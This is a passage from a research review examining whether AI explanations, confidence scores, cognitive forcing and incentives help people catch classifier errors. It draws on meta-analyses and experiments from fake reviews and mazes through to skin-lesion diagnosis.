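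The result may have been disappointing partly because the model's confidence was already a useful warning of errors. In both review tasks, the model made 8 errors in 50 reviews, and its confidence was below the median for 7 of them. A participant who knew this could have followed the model on the 25 more confident answers, with only one error, and concentrated on the other 25. The model was right on 18 of those, so she shouldn't have overruled it every time, but an explanation could still have helped her find the 7 errors. The adaptive highlights showed the evidence for both answers in these low-confidence cases. People then agreed with the model less often, but this helped only when they found the right answer themselves, and their final accuracy didn't significantly improve.

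Few participants seem to have used the explanations to check the model. Bansal and colleagues classified 409 comments on how people had used the advice. In 138 of them, people mentioned using the explanations, but only 17 mentioned using them to check the model's reasoning, while 29 mentioned using them to skim the text faster, a benefit that accuracy doesn't measure.

### Pooling the experiments

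In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues compared people deciding alone, with a model's prediction, and with both the prediction and an explanation. Participants read a short profile and predicted whether a person had a high income or whether a defendant would reoffend. The explanations were rules naming features that were enough to determine the model's prediction. According to the averages in Schemmer and colleagues, explanations raised accuracy from 70% to 73% on the income task and lowered it from 63.9% to 60% on the reoffending task. Alufaisan and colleagues concluded that the predictions tended to help people but the explanations added no specific benefit. One set of experiments with online workers can't settle the question, especially since results differ even between similar studies.

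A meta-analysis combines many such results into an average. Because the tests differ in difficulty and length, it first converts each result to a common scale, usually the standardised mean difference:

standardised mean difference = (average score with explanations − average score without) / standard deviation of individual scores

The standard deviation measures how widely participants' scores spread around their group's average. On the beer reviews, the average score was 88% with the model's simplest explanations and 89% with confidence alone. Dividing this difference by the standard deviation, about 5.5 points, gives a standardised mean difference of −0.18. Most of the analyses below use Hedges' g, a version of this measure that corrects for small samples. By a common convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

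An early meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues found an average effect of 0.07 (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.30) across 11 comparisons of explained advice with plain advice. They estimated that the true effect in another, similar study would probably lie between −0.59 and 0.74, so on this evidence explanations could do noticeable harm in one setting and noticeable good in another. Schemmer and colleagues counted a confidence score as an explanation, so two of the 11 comparisons tested only whether showing the model's confidence helps. For the same reason, they had to leave Bansal's experiments out of this comparison, because every group that received advice there also saw the model's confidence.

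*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) covers three times as many articles, 27 in all. It includes only classification tasks and only experiments with separate groups for each condition, which rules out experiments in which the same people go through all conditions, such as the melanoma study. It compares explained advice with prediction-only support across 7,706 participants, and with no support across 4,589.

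| Comparison | Standardised mean difference | 95% confidence interval | Accuracy points if the standard deviation is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained advice against no support | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 | 5.2 |
| Explained advice against prediction only, all studies | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 0.9 |
| The same, without studies at high risk of bias | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 | 0.7 |
| The same, only studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 | 0.5 |

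The last column makes the effects easier to picture. In the experiments that Schemmer and colleagues used to compare advice with and without explanations, the standard deviations of accuracy ranged from about 5 to 12 percentage points. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, an effect of 0.09 means 0.9 points of accuracy, or roughly one more correct decision in every 110. The gain would be about half a point with a standard deviation of 5, and 1.1 points with 12. The conversion is rough, partly because short tests give noisier scores, which increases the standard deviation.

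The first two rows come from partly different experiments, so the difference between them isn't an exact measure of the prediction's contribution. But it is large enough to show that most of the benefit of a prediction with an explanation comes from the prediction.

### How far to trust the small gain

Haag rated each study's risk of bias, meaning the risk that flaws in its design or reporting had distorted the result. Some studies didn't say how they had assigned people to groups, and others later excluded many participants from the analysis. The effect of adding explanations was 0.05 in the 17 studies he rated as low risk, 0.11 in the 12 he rated as raising some concerns and 0.28 in the 4 he rated as high risk. These differences were statistically significant.

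This pattern suggests that 0.09 is somewhat too high, but the true average may not be zero, since the interval for the low-risk studies extends up to 0.14 and so includes 0.09. There are only four high-risk studies, so their average could also partly reflect the tasks they used. On average, explanations of the kinds tested so far seem to add between zero and about one and a half points of accuracy, again using a standard deviation of 10.

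Averages can hide a few settings in which explanations work very well. Haag found five outliers among 68 comparisons. When he removed them, the average effect hardly changed, at 0.10, but most of the disagreement between the remaining studies disappeared. The typical experiment therefore shows a small effect, though the exceptions may still be informative. In one positive experiment in the earlier meta-analysis, people judged from a photograph whether a meal's fat content was above a certain threshold, and explanations raised their accuracy from 68% to 74%.

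Haag found no significant difference between the effects of different types of explanation (P = 0.49). Feature attribution had an average effect of 0.11, explanations by similar examples 0.07 and counterfactual explanations −0.02. Only the effect of feature attribution differed significantly from zero, but this doesn't show that it works better than the others. The interval for counterfactuals runs from −0.26 to 0.21, so they could be a little harmful or a little helpful. Haag thinks an explanation's effect depends on how well it fits the task, e.g. whether it presents the information in a form that people need for the decision. That is plausible, but he didn't measure fit, and the idea will only be useful if researchers can say in advance which explanations fit which tasks.

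The pooled data are harder to apply to oversight partly because the comparison groups differed. In some experiments, people without explanations saw the model's confidence, and in others they didn't. Haag combined both kinds of experiment to have enough data. As the beer reviews show, people can already use confidence to identify likely errors, so explanations may have less to add when confidence is shown.

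Haag pooled overall accuracy, which can rise just because people follow an accurate model more often. He wanted to test whether the effect depends on the model's accuracy, but too few studies reported the necessary figures. The small positive average therefore supports the claim that explanations help people decide slightly better, but it is much weaker evidence that they help people oversee a model.

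### Compared with the better of person and model

Haag's comparison leaves open whether a person should be involved in the decision at all. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) addresses this question using 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23, confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

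The second benchmark is much stricter than Haag's. In an experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, again on fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the model alone 73%, and people with the model 69%. Suppose adding explanations had raised the last figure to 71%. That would be a 2-point improvement by Haag's measure, but a 2-point loss by Vaccaro's, because the team would still be less accurate than the model alone. Haag's positive average and Vaccaro's negative one are therefore compatible.

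Vaccaro and colleagues then looked for features of the experiments that could account for why their results varied so much. Neither showing people explanations nor showing them the model's confidence made a significant difference, and they suggest that researchers give both less attention. But this part of their analysis compares different experiments. Those with explanations may have used harder tasks or weaker models, which could hide a benefit or create a false one. Haag's average comes from experiments that compared people with and without explanations on the same task, so it is better evidence of what explanations add.

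When people alone were better than the model, the two together beat either alone (g = 0.46), but when the model was better, the combination did worse than the model (g = −0.54). In a second task from the experiment with fake reviews, people classified pictures of birds. They were right 81% of the time alone, the model was right 73% of the time, as before, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the model. If so, explanations are least likely to help with the most accurate classifiers, because their users are often the least able to judge whether a reason is sound.

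A referee of an early version of this work objected that people insist on human oversight of accurate systems because they worry about rare, serious errors, which average performance doesn't capture (*Peer Review Information*, Nature Human Behaviour). Suppose a doctor reviewing a classifier's answers for 1,000 lesions catches two melanomas that it missed, but has six moles removed that it had correctly called harmless. Accuracy falls by 0.4 percentage points, but most patients would probably still want her to review the answers. In the final paper, Vaccaro and colleagues accept that it may be right to involve people for this reason, and suggest measures that weight each error by how serious it is.

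The objection applies equally to the evidence on explanations, since an explanation might help with rare, serious errors even if it doesn't improve decisions on average. Existing experiments are badly suited to testing this. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined all 74 papers in Vaccaro's analysis and found that participants typically judged 30 cases. If a model is wrong once in 100 cases, about three in four participants would see no errors in 30 cases. Researchers usually avoid this problem by using a less accurate model or picking cases on which it fails more often. But people who see an error every six cases may stay more alert than a doctor who sees one a month. All 370 effect sizes from these papers also came from artificial settings rather than routine work.

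### Do explanations need feedback to work?

Berger and colleagues offer a more hopeful account of the disappointing averages. People can learn which of a model's reasons to trust only if they find out whether its answers were right, but only 10 of the 74 papers had conditions in which participants learned the correct answer during the main task, usually after every case. The typical experiment was one session without practice or feedback, so participants had little chance to discover, for example, that the model's highlights look sensible even when it is wrong.

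To test this idea, Berger and colleagues grouped the effect sizes by whether people had received explanations and feedback, again using the better of person and model as the benchmark. The average effect was −0.31 (interval −0.48 to −0.11) with explanations but no feedback, and +0.30 with both. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations improve joint performance only when feedback lets people learn how reliable the model is.

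The evidence that explanations help when people also get feedback is thin. There were 148 effect sizes for explanations without feedback but only 24, from five publications, for explanations with it. The interval for explanations with feedback runs from −0.18 to 0.48, which includes zero. The estimated difference between the two groups is 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94, so the experiments with feedback probably did have better results, but the reason is much less certain.

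None of the experiments randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the experiments with feedback may have had better results because of their tasks, their participants or the relative skill of people and model. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis, adjusting for each of Vaccaro's other factors in turn, and the direction of the results stayed the same. But with so few publications in one group, these adjustments can't separate the effect of feedback from the effects of everything else those experiments had in common.

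Bansal's experiments, which include the beer reviews, are among the five publications because participants learned after every item whether they had been right. People with explanations beat both the model and people working alone, so the experiments count as successes for explanations with feedback. Counting them this way can mislead, because people who saw only the model's confidence and received the same feedback did about equally well. Alufaisan's experiments also gave feedback, and there explanations helped on one task and hurt on the other. The researchers assigned explanations at random in both publications, and feedback did not make explanations reliably better than the prediction alone in either one.

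Feedback may still matter over longer periods. Participants in these experiments saw a few dozen cases, whereas a doctor may use the same classifier for years. Only three of the ten papers with feedback examined how people's use of the model changed over time, and the other seven averaged participants' early and late attempts together. Berger and colleagues looked at three studies with trial-by-trial data and found that people learned to follow a better-performing model only when they had informative signals to learn from.

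A direct test would randomly assign people to receive plain or explained advice, with or without feedback. If Berger and colleagues are right, explanations should help clearly more in the groups with feedback than in those without it, particularly in the later cases. A test of a skin classifier should also imitate the feedback that doctors actually get. A dermatologist who removes a mole learns from the biopsy, usually days later, whether she was right to do so, but if she leaves it alone, she may never find out.

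## Why do people accept wrong advice that comes with an explanation, and what reduces it?

On two of Bansal's three tasks, the model's explanations made people more likely to accept its wrong answers. Researchers have proposed several causes of this overreliance, and each suggests a different remedy.

### A sign of competence

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) argues that people form a general impression of how good the model is and rarely evaluate each explanation on its content. On this account, the mere presence of an explanation improves that impression. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment that fits this account, in which explanations without any information raised trust in a recommender system nearly as much as real ones did. Similarly, the random highlights in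 the fake hotel reviews produced most of the gain that real highlights did.

If people aren't thinking about the explanations, one remedy is to get them to do so. Medicine already uses cognitive forcing functions, such as checklists or a pause before settling on a diagnosis, to interrupt quick judgments at the moment of decision. Buçinca and colleagues tested the idea by showing 199 online participants photographs of meals. For each meal, participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI found the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing a different one.

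The AI's explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised in the photograph and gave the carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity of each suggested replacement. When the AI was wrong, the list left out the main source of carbohydrates, so anyone who compared the list with the photograph could have found the mistake.

Some participants saw the advice and explanation immediately, and others worked without the AI. In the three forcing designs, participants either made their own decision before seeing the advice and could then revise it, waited 30 seconds for the advice, or had to click a button to see it.

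| | No AI | Advice and explanation at once | With cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of correct choices when the AI was wrong, but people who got no AI advice still did much better on the same meals. Forcing did not significantly improve results over all meals. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to think that deciding first works better than a delay.

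Every participant who got advice also got an explanation, so the experiment can't show that the explanations caused the overreliance, or that forcing worked by getting people to read them. Forcing might have worked equally well with advice alone.

Participants found the forcing designs more complex, rating them 2.95 on a five-point scale against 2.64. On average, they also trusted and liked the forcing designs slightly less, but these differences were not significant. Across all the designs, people handled wrong advice best when using the ones they trusted and liked least. A hospital that lets its doctors choose their favourite interface may therefore end up with one that helps them catch few errors.

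Buçinca and colleagues also divided participants by need for cognition, a personality trait describing how much someone enjoys mental effort. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share who picked the right ingredient from 8% to 29% in the group with a high need for cognition, and from 9% to 26% in the other group. The groups differed more on the complete task, which also required picking the best replacement. The high group improved from 2% to 11%, while the low group's rise from 3% to 6% was not significant. Only the high group, which gained more, trusted and liked the forcing designs significantly less than the simple ones.

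Deciding first can also cause the opposite mistake, rejecting correct advice. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran two trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players teamed up with 16 AI systems. On some questions, the human players agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two AI teammates with confidence scores and written explanations, and then gave a final answer. Overreliance was rare, at 1.7%, and underreliance somewhat more common, at 3.9%. But when one AI teammate had agreed with the humans' wrong answer, underreliance rose to 64.5%. All the teams answered first, so the study doesn't show how they would have done if they had seen the advice first. The players were also skilled and playing to win, unlike most participants in online experiments.

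### The effort of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues think overreliance is partly a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they expect to gain from it. If reading the explanation is as much work as doing the task, it saves them no effort, and they may accept the answer without checking it. Explanations should therefore reduce overreliance when the task is hard but the explanation is easy to check.

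They tested this in five experiments with 731 online participants, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI picked the right exit 80% of the time, while people working alone in pilot studies were right 83.5% of the time. Some participants saw only the AI's answer. Others also saw its path marked in the maze. When the answer was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it to the end could find the error.

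The mazes were grids of 10 × 10, 25 × 25 or 50 × 50 squares. The marked path made no difference to overreliance in the small mazes but clearly reduced it in the large ones. If the published estimates are log-odds, as the kind of data implies, the odds of accepting a wrong answer in the large mazes were about six times as high without the path as with it (95% interval 2.4 to 16). In the medium mazes, the estimated odds were about 2.5 times as high without the path, but the interval includes no difference. The path also made people more accurate overall in the large mazes, although the researchers had not planned that analysis.

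Another experiment gave some participants the same path as a list of directions ("left, up, right..."), which they had to transfer to the maze step by step. They accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the line, in both the medium and the large mazes. In another unplanned analysis, people with written directions accepted about as many wrong answers as people with no explanation. This counts somewhat against the competence account, which predicts that even an unread explanation will make people more trusting. However, the researchers had designed the experiment to keep trust from affecting the results, for instance by always calling the AI's answers "suggestions".

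Vasconcelos and colleagues then tried to make errors as obvious as possible by colouring the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. Nobody accepted a wrong answer, but only 15 people saw this version, with about three wrong answers each, so the true rate could still be several per cent. A system that can colour the illegal part of its path can already detect that its answer is wrong, so it could have withheld the answer instead. This kind of explanation is also unusual because it needs a rule for checking the answer, and a skin classifier has no such rule for checking its diagnosis.

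Participants also valued explanations more when the explanations saved them more work. When they could give up part of their pay for an explanation, they gave up about 17 more credits out of 100 in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a marked path than for written directions.

It isn't clear how far these results apply beyond mazes. Vasconcelos and colleagues had first tried the same idea with questions about Wikipedia passages, highlighting the AI's answer in the text. They saw no large effect and stopped early. Many participants said they had skimmed or searched the passages, and the researchers concluded that even five paragraphs were too easy for explanations to save much effort.

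### Paying people to check

If people accept advice to save effort, they should accept less wrong advice when mistakes cost them more money. In another of the maze experiments, 114 people earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each maze they got right. They accepted fewer wrong answers when the pay was higher.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, describe this trade-off with a formula. Suppose a person earns γ for a correct decision and loses β for a wrong one, and working out the answer herself costs her effort worth λ. The AI is right with probability P_AI, and she would be right with probability P_H. If she accepts the advice, she can expect P_AI·γ − (1−P_AI)·β. If she works alone, she can expect P_H·γ − (1−P_H)·β − λ. Accepting is therefore at least as good for her whenever

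P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ+β).

For example, suppose a correct decision earns 6 pence, a wrong one earns nothing, and working alone takes effort worth 1 penny. Someone who would be right 80% of the time alone should then accept advice that is right only 65% of the time, because she can expect 3.9 pence from accepting it and 3.8 from working alone, after subtracting the effort. She overrelies on the advice without misjudging anything, so better information about the model would not change her decision. Higher stakes would change it, as would an explanation that made the answer easier to check.

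Holstein and colleagues propose a bonus θ for working out the right answer oneself. It offsets the effort exactly when θ = λ/P_H. They tested two versions with 180 people who classified distorted photographs with an AI's advice. The set included photographs on which people usually did better than the AI, worse, or about equally well. A control group earned 6 pence for each correct answer. The other two groups earned 3 pence, plus a bonus if they chose to solve the photograph themselves and got it right. One could earn a 3-pence bonus on any photograph, and the other a 6-pence bonus only on photographs where the AI's confidence was low. All three groups could see the AI's confidence.

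The bonus offered only on low-confidence images reduced overreliance and made the final decisions more accurate. When the bonus applied to every image, people began to pursue it at the expense of accuracy, and it also paid them to reject advice on images where the AI was better than they were. A hospital that rewarded doctors for overruling their classifier would risk the same problem.

### When the explanation cannot settle the answer

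Even well-paid participants with plenty of time can't find an error if the explanation gives them nothing to check the answer against. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that this is the main reason explanations so often disappoint. It holds that an explanation helps people decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer.

A marked path through a maze makes a proposed way out easy to check. Finding a way out may require trying many dead ends, but checking the marked route takes only as long as tracing it. Many problems in computer science are like this. For example, finding a way to colour a network with three colours so that no two connected points match can be very slow, but checking a proposed colouring takes one look at each connection.

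Highlighted words in a film review, by contrast, may not be enough for a reader to check the model's answer. In Fok and Weld's example, a model calls a review positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects and the theme. The praise is real, and the highlights may show exactly what influenced the model. But the review ends by calling the film terrible, and the reader can only find that out by reading the rest, which is the whole task. If someone instead asks where Albert Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a reliable source is enough to confirm the answer. The usefulness of a highlight for checking an answer therefore depends on whether the highlighted text is enough to establish it.

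An explanation can also prove one answer without being able to prove the opposite. A legal path proves that a maze has a way out, but if the path shown goes through a wall, the maze may still have another way out. And if the task is to find the nearest of three exits, the reader would need to see the shortest path to each.

Explanations of a classifier's decision can at most reveal a flaw in its reasoning, as when a lung cancer model highlights something outside the lung. Fok and Weld give two reasons why this rarely helps. The model may be wrong for a reason that looks sensible, so the reader misses the error, or right for a bad reason, so the reader rejects a correct answer. Even if she avoids that mistake, she still has to solve the problem from scratch.

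They conclude that faithfulness matters less than verifiability for a single decision. A person checking a route doesn't need to know how the computer found it. By the same argument, a very poor model can be useful if its answers are easy to verify. Suppose a person classifies images into 1,000 categories and is right 80% of the time. If she could always tell when an AI was right, even one with 10% accuracy would raise her accuracy to 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82%, assuming she is still right 80% of the time on the images it gets wrong.

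To support their theory, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. In five of them, they judged that the explanations let people verify the model's answer, and in all five, people and model together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, the team did not do better than both. In the remaining three it did, but it also did so when people saw only the model's answer and confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known. They counted written arguments as verifiable in some question-answering experiments and not in others, and other researchers might have classified them differently. A stronger test would have people rate, before anyone runs the experiment, how easily the explanations can be checked.

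The tournament provides some independent support. The trivia players abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when the AI's explanation cited specific clues from the question, which they could check against what they knew. But they also trusted explanations that contained quotations or merely resembled the question, though neither feature predicted a correct answer.

A doctor can't easily use a skin classifier's explanation to verify its diagnosis. The doctor can check whether the sign it names is present, but the sign doesn't establish that the lesion is a melanoma. Predictions about the future are even harder to verify. No explanation lets a judge verify that a defendant will reoffend, because that depends partly on events that haven't happened yet.

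### Detail that distracts

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether seeing exactly how a simple model works helps people find its errors. Their four experiments, with 3,800 participants and hypotheses registered in advance, are among the largest on the subject.

Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that multiplied each feature by a fixed weight and added up the results. Some saw the weights, and others saw only the predicted price. The model used either two features (floor area and number of bathrooms) or all eight that participants could see. Its predictions were the same in every version, so any differences in people's estimates between versions could come only from the presentation.

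In the first experiment, 1,250 people judged twelve apartments. The last two were odd, with more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at predicting its prices, so they understood it better. But on ordinary apartments they followed its advice no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box, although following it would have made them more accurate. On the two odd apartments, people who saw the weights were less likely to correct the model's mistake. The second experiment used lower prices, closer to those in the rest of the United States, and produced much the same results.

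The researchers suspected that the table of numbers had distracted people from the apartment itself, and two later experiments fit this idea. In one, participants made their own estimate before seeing the model, and those who saw its weights corrected its errors better than participants who saw the weights in the first two experiments. Other differences between the experiments could have contributed to this improvement. The last experiment is better evidence because the researchers randomly assigned some people to see a note pointing out that an apartment had an unusual layout. With the note, the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared.

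The note described the apartment, not how the model worked. A doctor using a skin classifier might get a similar warning that a photograph differs from nearly all of those in the training data. She would then have reason to look carefully, even without knowing why the classifier had answered "naevus".

These results also complicate the argument from the pneumonia model, whose readable rule about asthma exposed a dangerous error. A doctor deciding whether to install a model studies its rules to find mistakes, but someone pricing one apartment after another is trying to settle on a price and may not notice that a weight makes no sense for a particular apartment.

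### Explanations people would rather not see

In most of these experiments, participants saw the explanation whether they wanted it or not, but in ordinary work they may have to open it. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* summarises a 2025 working paper by the economist Alex Chan on whether people choose to see explanations. Participants acted as loan officers and divided a real, interest-free loan of $10,000 between two unemployed borrowers, one classified by an AI as low risk and the other as high risk. About 80% chose to see the AI's risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation.

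Participants who earned more if the borrowers repaid were more likely than others to look at the scores and also more likely to avoid the explanation, particularly if they knew it might involve race and gender. When the researcher had drawn attention to auditing for fairness, they skipped the explanation about 10 percentage points more often than people whose pay did not depend on repayment. The gap almost vanished when arbitrary details replaced the demographic information. These participants seem to have wanted to use the prediction without finding out that it might be discriminatory.

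Paying more for correct answers reduced overreliance in the maze experiments, but a stake in the outcome can also give people a reason not to look at explanations. A bank that wants its staff to oversee a credit classifier should probably show them the explanations automatically, especially if their pay depends on loan repayment.

A second experiment removed fairness as a factor and found a different obstacle. An AI had labelled a loan "high risk", possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. Participants said how much they would pay to find out whether that gap was the reason. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent the two years on a full-time professional course. This should have made the explanation more valuable, because a label based on the gap would be unreliable. Yet the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose (by 23.7%) only when the researcher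 led them through the reasoning.

Chan's participants had private knowledge that should make an explanation useful, but they mostly didn't recognize this. Training could address the problem, though how much they were willing to pay for an explanation doesn't show how well they would have used it.

### Showing confidence instead

A confidence score is much simpler than an explanation and may give people what they need. A model's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so that about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are correct. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) tested whether such scores help people decide when to follow a model. In the first experiment, 72 people judged from eight facts about a person, such as age and occupation, whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year.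 The model was about 84% accurate, and training and background statistics brought participants to a comparable level. Half of the participants saw the model's confidence, in the form "correct N times out of 10" for similar people.

People who saw the model's confidence relied on the model more when its confidence was high and less when it was low. In a second experiment, explanations of individual predictions had no perceptible effect of this kind. Zhang and colleagues had thought that people might rely on a prediction less if no feature stood out in its explanation, but this didn't seem to happen. The groups were small, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed.

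However, confidence scores did not make the final decisions more accurate. A person can use them to see which answers to doubt, but accuracy improves only if she does better than the model on those cases. If she and the model are each right on 60% of the model's least certain cases, accuracy stays the same when she decides them herself. In this experiment, people and model had nearly the same information. Some participants knew one fact that their model lacked, the marital status of the person in each case, but leaving it out had lowered the model's accuracy by only about one percentage point. A doctor who can examine the patient or order a biopsy has more information to add in doubtful cases.

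An AI's stated confidence is also useful only if it is well calibrated on the cases where people need it. In the trivia tournaments, when a team and the AI disagreed, using the AI's confidence to choose between their answers would have worked hardly better than chance. In the experiment with meals, a warning that the AI was unsure made no significant difference when people saw it together with the advice and the explanation.

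### Catching errors or rejecting more advice?

A remedy can reduce overreliance by making people ignore the model, but then they also lose its good advice. The results on cognitive forcing allow a rough check for this. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, the averages imply that when it was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw the advice at once, and about 67% with forcing. People without the AI got about 40% of those same meals right.

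Forcing seems to have helped people tell good advice from bad, rather than only making some of them ignore the AI. When the advice was wrong, it raised success from 8% to 27%, nearly half the distance to the 49% that people reached alone. If it had done this only by making people ignore the AI, nearly half of them would have had to do so, and success when the advice was right would have fallen by about 15 points instead of about 5. These figures come from rounded averages and are quite uncertain.

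Catching more wrong advice doesn't guarantee better decisions overall, because people may also reject more right advice. A 19-point gain in accuracy when the advice is wrong and a 5-point loss when it is right roughly cancel out if the model is right 75% of the time. If the model were right 90% of the time, the same changes would lower overall accuracy by about 2.6 points. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision, which would limit this loss and annoy users less.

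The marked paths in the large mazes are the clearest example of an explanation helping people detect errors, because overreliance fell while overall accuracy rose. The note about unusual apartments restored people's ability to correct large errors, but only to about the level of people who had never seen the model's weights. A bonus for independent work improved decisions when it applied to the model's doubtful answers, but a bonus on every image rewarded people for rejecting the model's answers whether or not they were right. Vasconcelos and colleagues reported only that people accepted fewer wrong answers with the 50-cent payment in the mazes, so they may have rejected more right ones too.

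Confidence scores help people rely more on answers that are likely to be right, but they don't give people the knowledge to correct the wrong ones. Sometimes nobody has that knowledge, and then accepting a wrong answer isn't a failure of oversight. Fok and Weld imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If she is unsure of the answer and can't check it, she should accept the AI's, even though it will occasionally be wrong. They would therefore judge reliance by whether the AI could be expected to do better than the person, given what she knew at the time.

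## Do explanations help in medical diagnosis?

Most participants in the experiments described so far were online workers with no special training for the task. Doctors may make better use of explanations because they know, for example, which features of a rash matter. Two 2026 studies tested doctors with explanations written by language models, and their main results seem to conflict. Primary care physicians diagnosing skin diseases gained least when the advice came with such an explanation, while radiologists diagnosing patients from scans gained most.

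The preprint *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the skin study's two experiments, one with the general public and one with physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the final version on 4 August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia DBMI, the lead author's university department.

### Lay people judging moles

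In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training had a short lesson on warning signs of melanoma, such as an asymmetric shape or an irregular border. Each person then judged 12 photographs, six of melanomas and six of naevi. The researchers chose the photographs so that the classifier was right on exactly 10 of the 12 for every participant, which is close to its real accuracy.

Each participant received one of four forms of advice, assigned at random. One group saw only the classifier's prediction and its confidence. Another saw a Grad-CAM heat map, and a third saw three similar photographs. The fourth read a few bullet points written by GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model that can process images.

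The classifier made the diagnosis. The researchers then gave GPT-4V the photograph and the classifier's label and told it to explain that label, whether or not the label was right. Its bullet points therefore gave reasons for the label but were not based on how the classifier had computed it. The similar photographs were also one-sided, because they all had the label the classifier had predicted.

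The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from people's unaided answers to their answers with advice.

| Form of advice | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Language-model explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

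The more a form of advice helped people when the classifier was right, the more it hurt them when the classifier was wrong. This would happen if people simply followed some forms of advice more often than others, but not if they could tell good advice from bad.

The last column follows from the other two. As in the formula for team accuracy, each change counts in proportion to how often the classifier was right or wrong:

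(10/12) × 13.4 − (2/12) × 21.1 = 7.7 for the language-model explanation

(10/12) × 8.6 − (2/12) × 14.6 = 4.7 for the bare prediction, which matches the reported 4.8 apart from rounding.

The statistical evidence for the language model's effect is moderate. Compared with the prediction alone, adding the language model's text did not significantly increase either the benefit when the classifier was right (P = 0.18) or the harm when it was wrong (P = 0.11). The text did significantly widen the gap between the two (P = 0.03), and that gap is the better measure of how strongly people follow advice regardless of its quality.

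Further results suggest that the text persuaded people by how it sounded. Three dermatologists had rated how correct and informative the explanations were. When the classifier was right but the explanation was rated poor, people gained about 11 points more from the language model's text than from a heat map, and about 9 more than from similar photographs. When the classifier was wrong and the explanation was rated highly, people did 12 points worse with the text than with a heat map.

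Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4V rarely described signs that weren't in the photograph. More often, it cited signs that were only partly present or hard to see. In one case, the classifier had labelled an abnormal-looking but benign mole as a melanoma, and the explanation was that one half of the mole did not match the other. A lay person who checked this would probably have agreed, and would then have had a plausible reason to believe a wrong diagnosis.

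With advice, people were right on 75.8% of the photographs on average, up from 69.7%. The classifier was right on 83.3%, so they would have done better by copying it every time.

### How accurate does the model have to be?

The language model's explanations made right advice more helpful and wrong advice more harmful, so their value depends on how often the classifier is right. Compared with the bare prediction, they added 4.8 points when the classifier was right (13.4 − 8.6) and cost 6.5 points when it was wrong (21.1 − 14.6). If p is the classifier's accuracy and these changes stay the same, the advantage of the explanation is

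4.8p − 6.5(1−p),

which is zero at p = 6.5/11.3, or about 57.5%. The next table applies the same arithmetic to classifiers of different accuracy.

| Classifier's accuracy | Change with bare prediction | Change with language-model explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | +7.4 | +11.7 |
| 83.3% (as in the study) | +4.7 | +7.7 |
| 70% | +1.6 | +3.1 |
| 60% | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| 50% | −3.0 | −3.9 |

With a classifier that is 57.5% accurate, people would do worse with either form of advice than alone. The bare prediction helps only above about 63% accuracy, and the explained prediction only above about 61%. On these figures, a developer who cared only about average accuracy would include the explanation with any classifier worth using. This conclusion is more favourable to explanations than the "double-edged sword" in the preprint's title suggests.

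It depends on two doubtful assumptions. The first is that people would respond to a poor classifier as they did to this one. They would probably follow it less if they learned from experience that it often failed, but without feedback they might not notice its failures.

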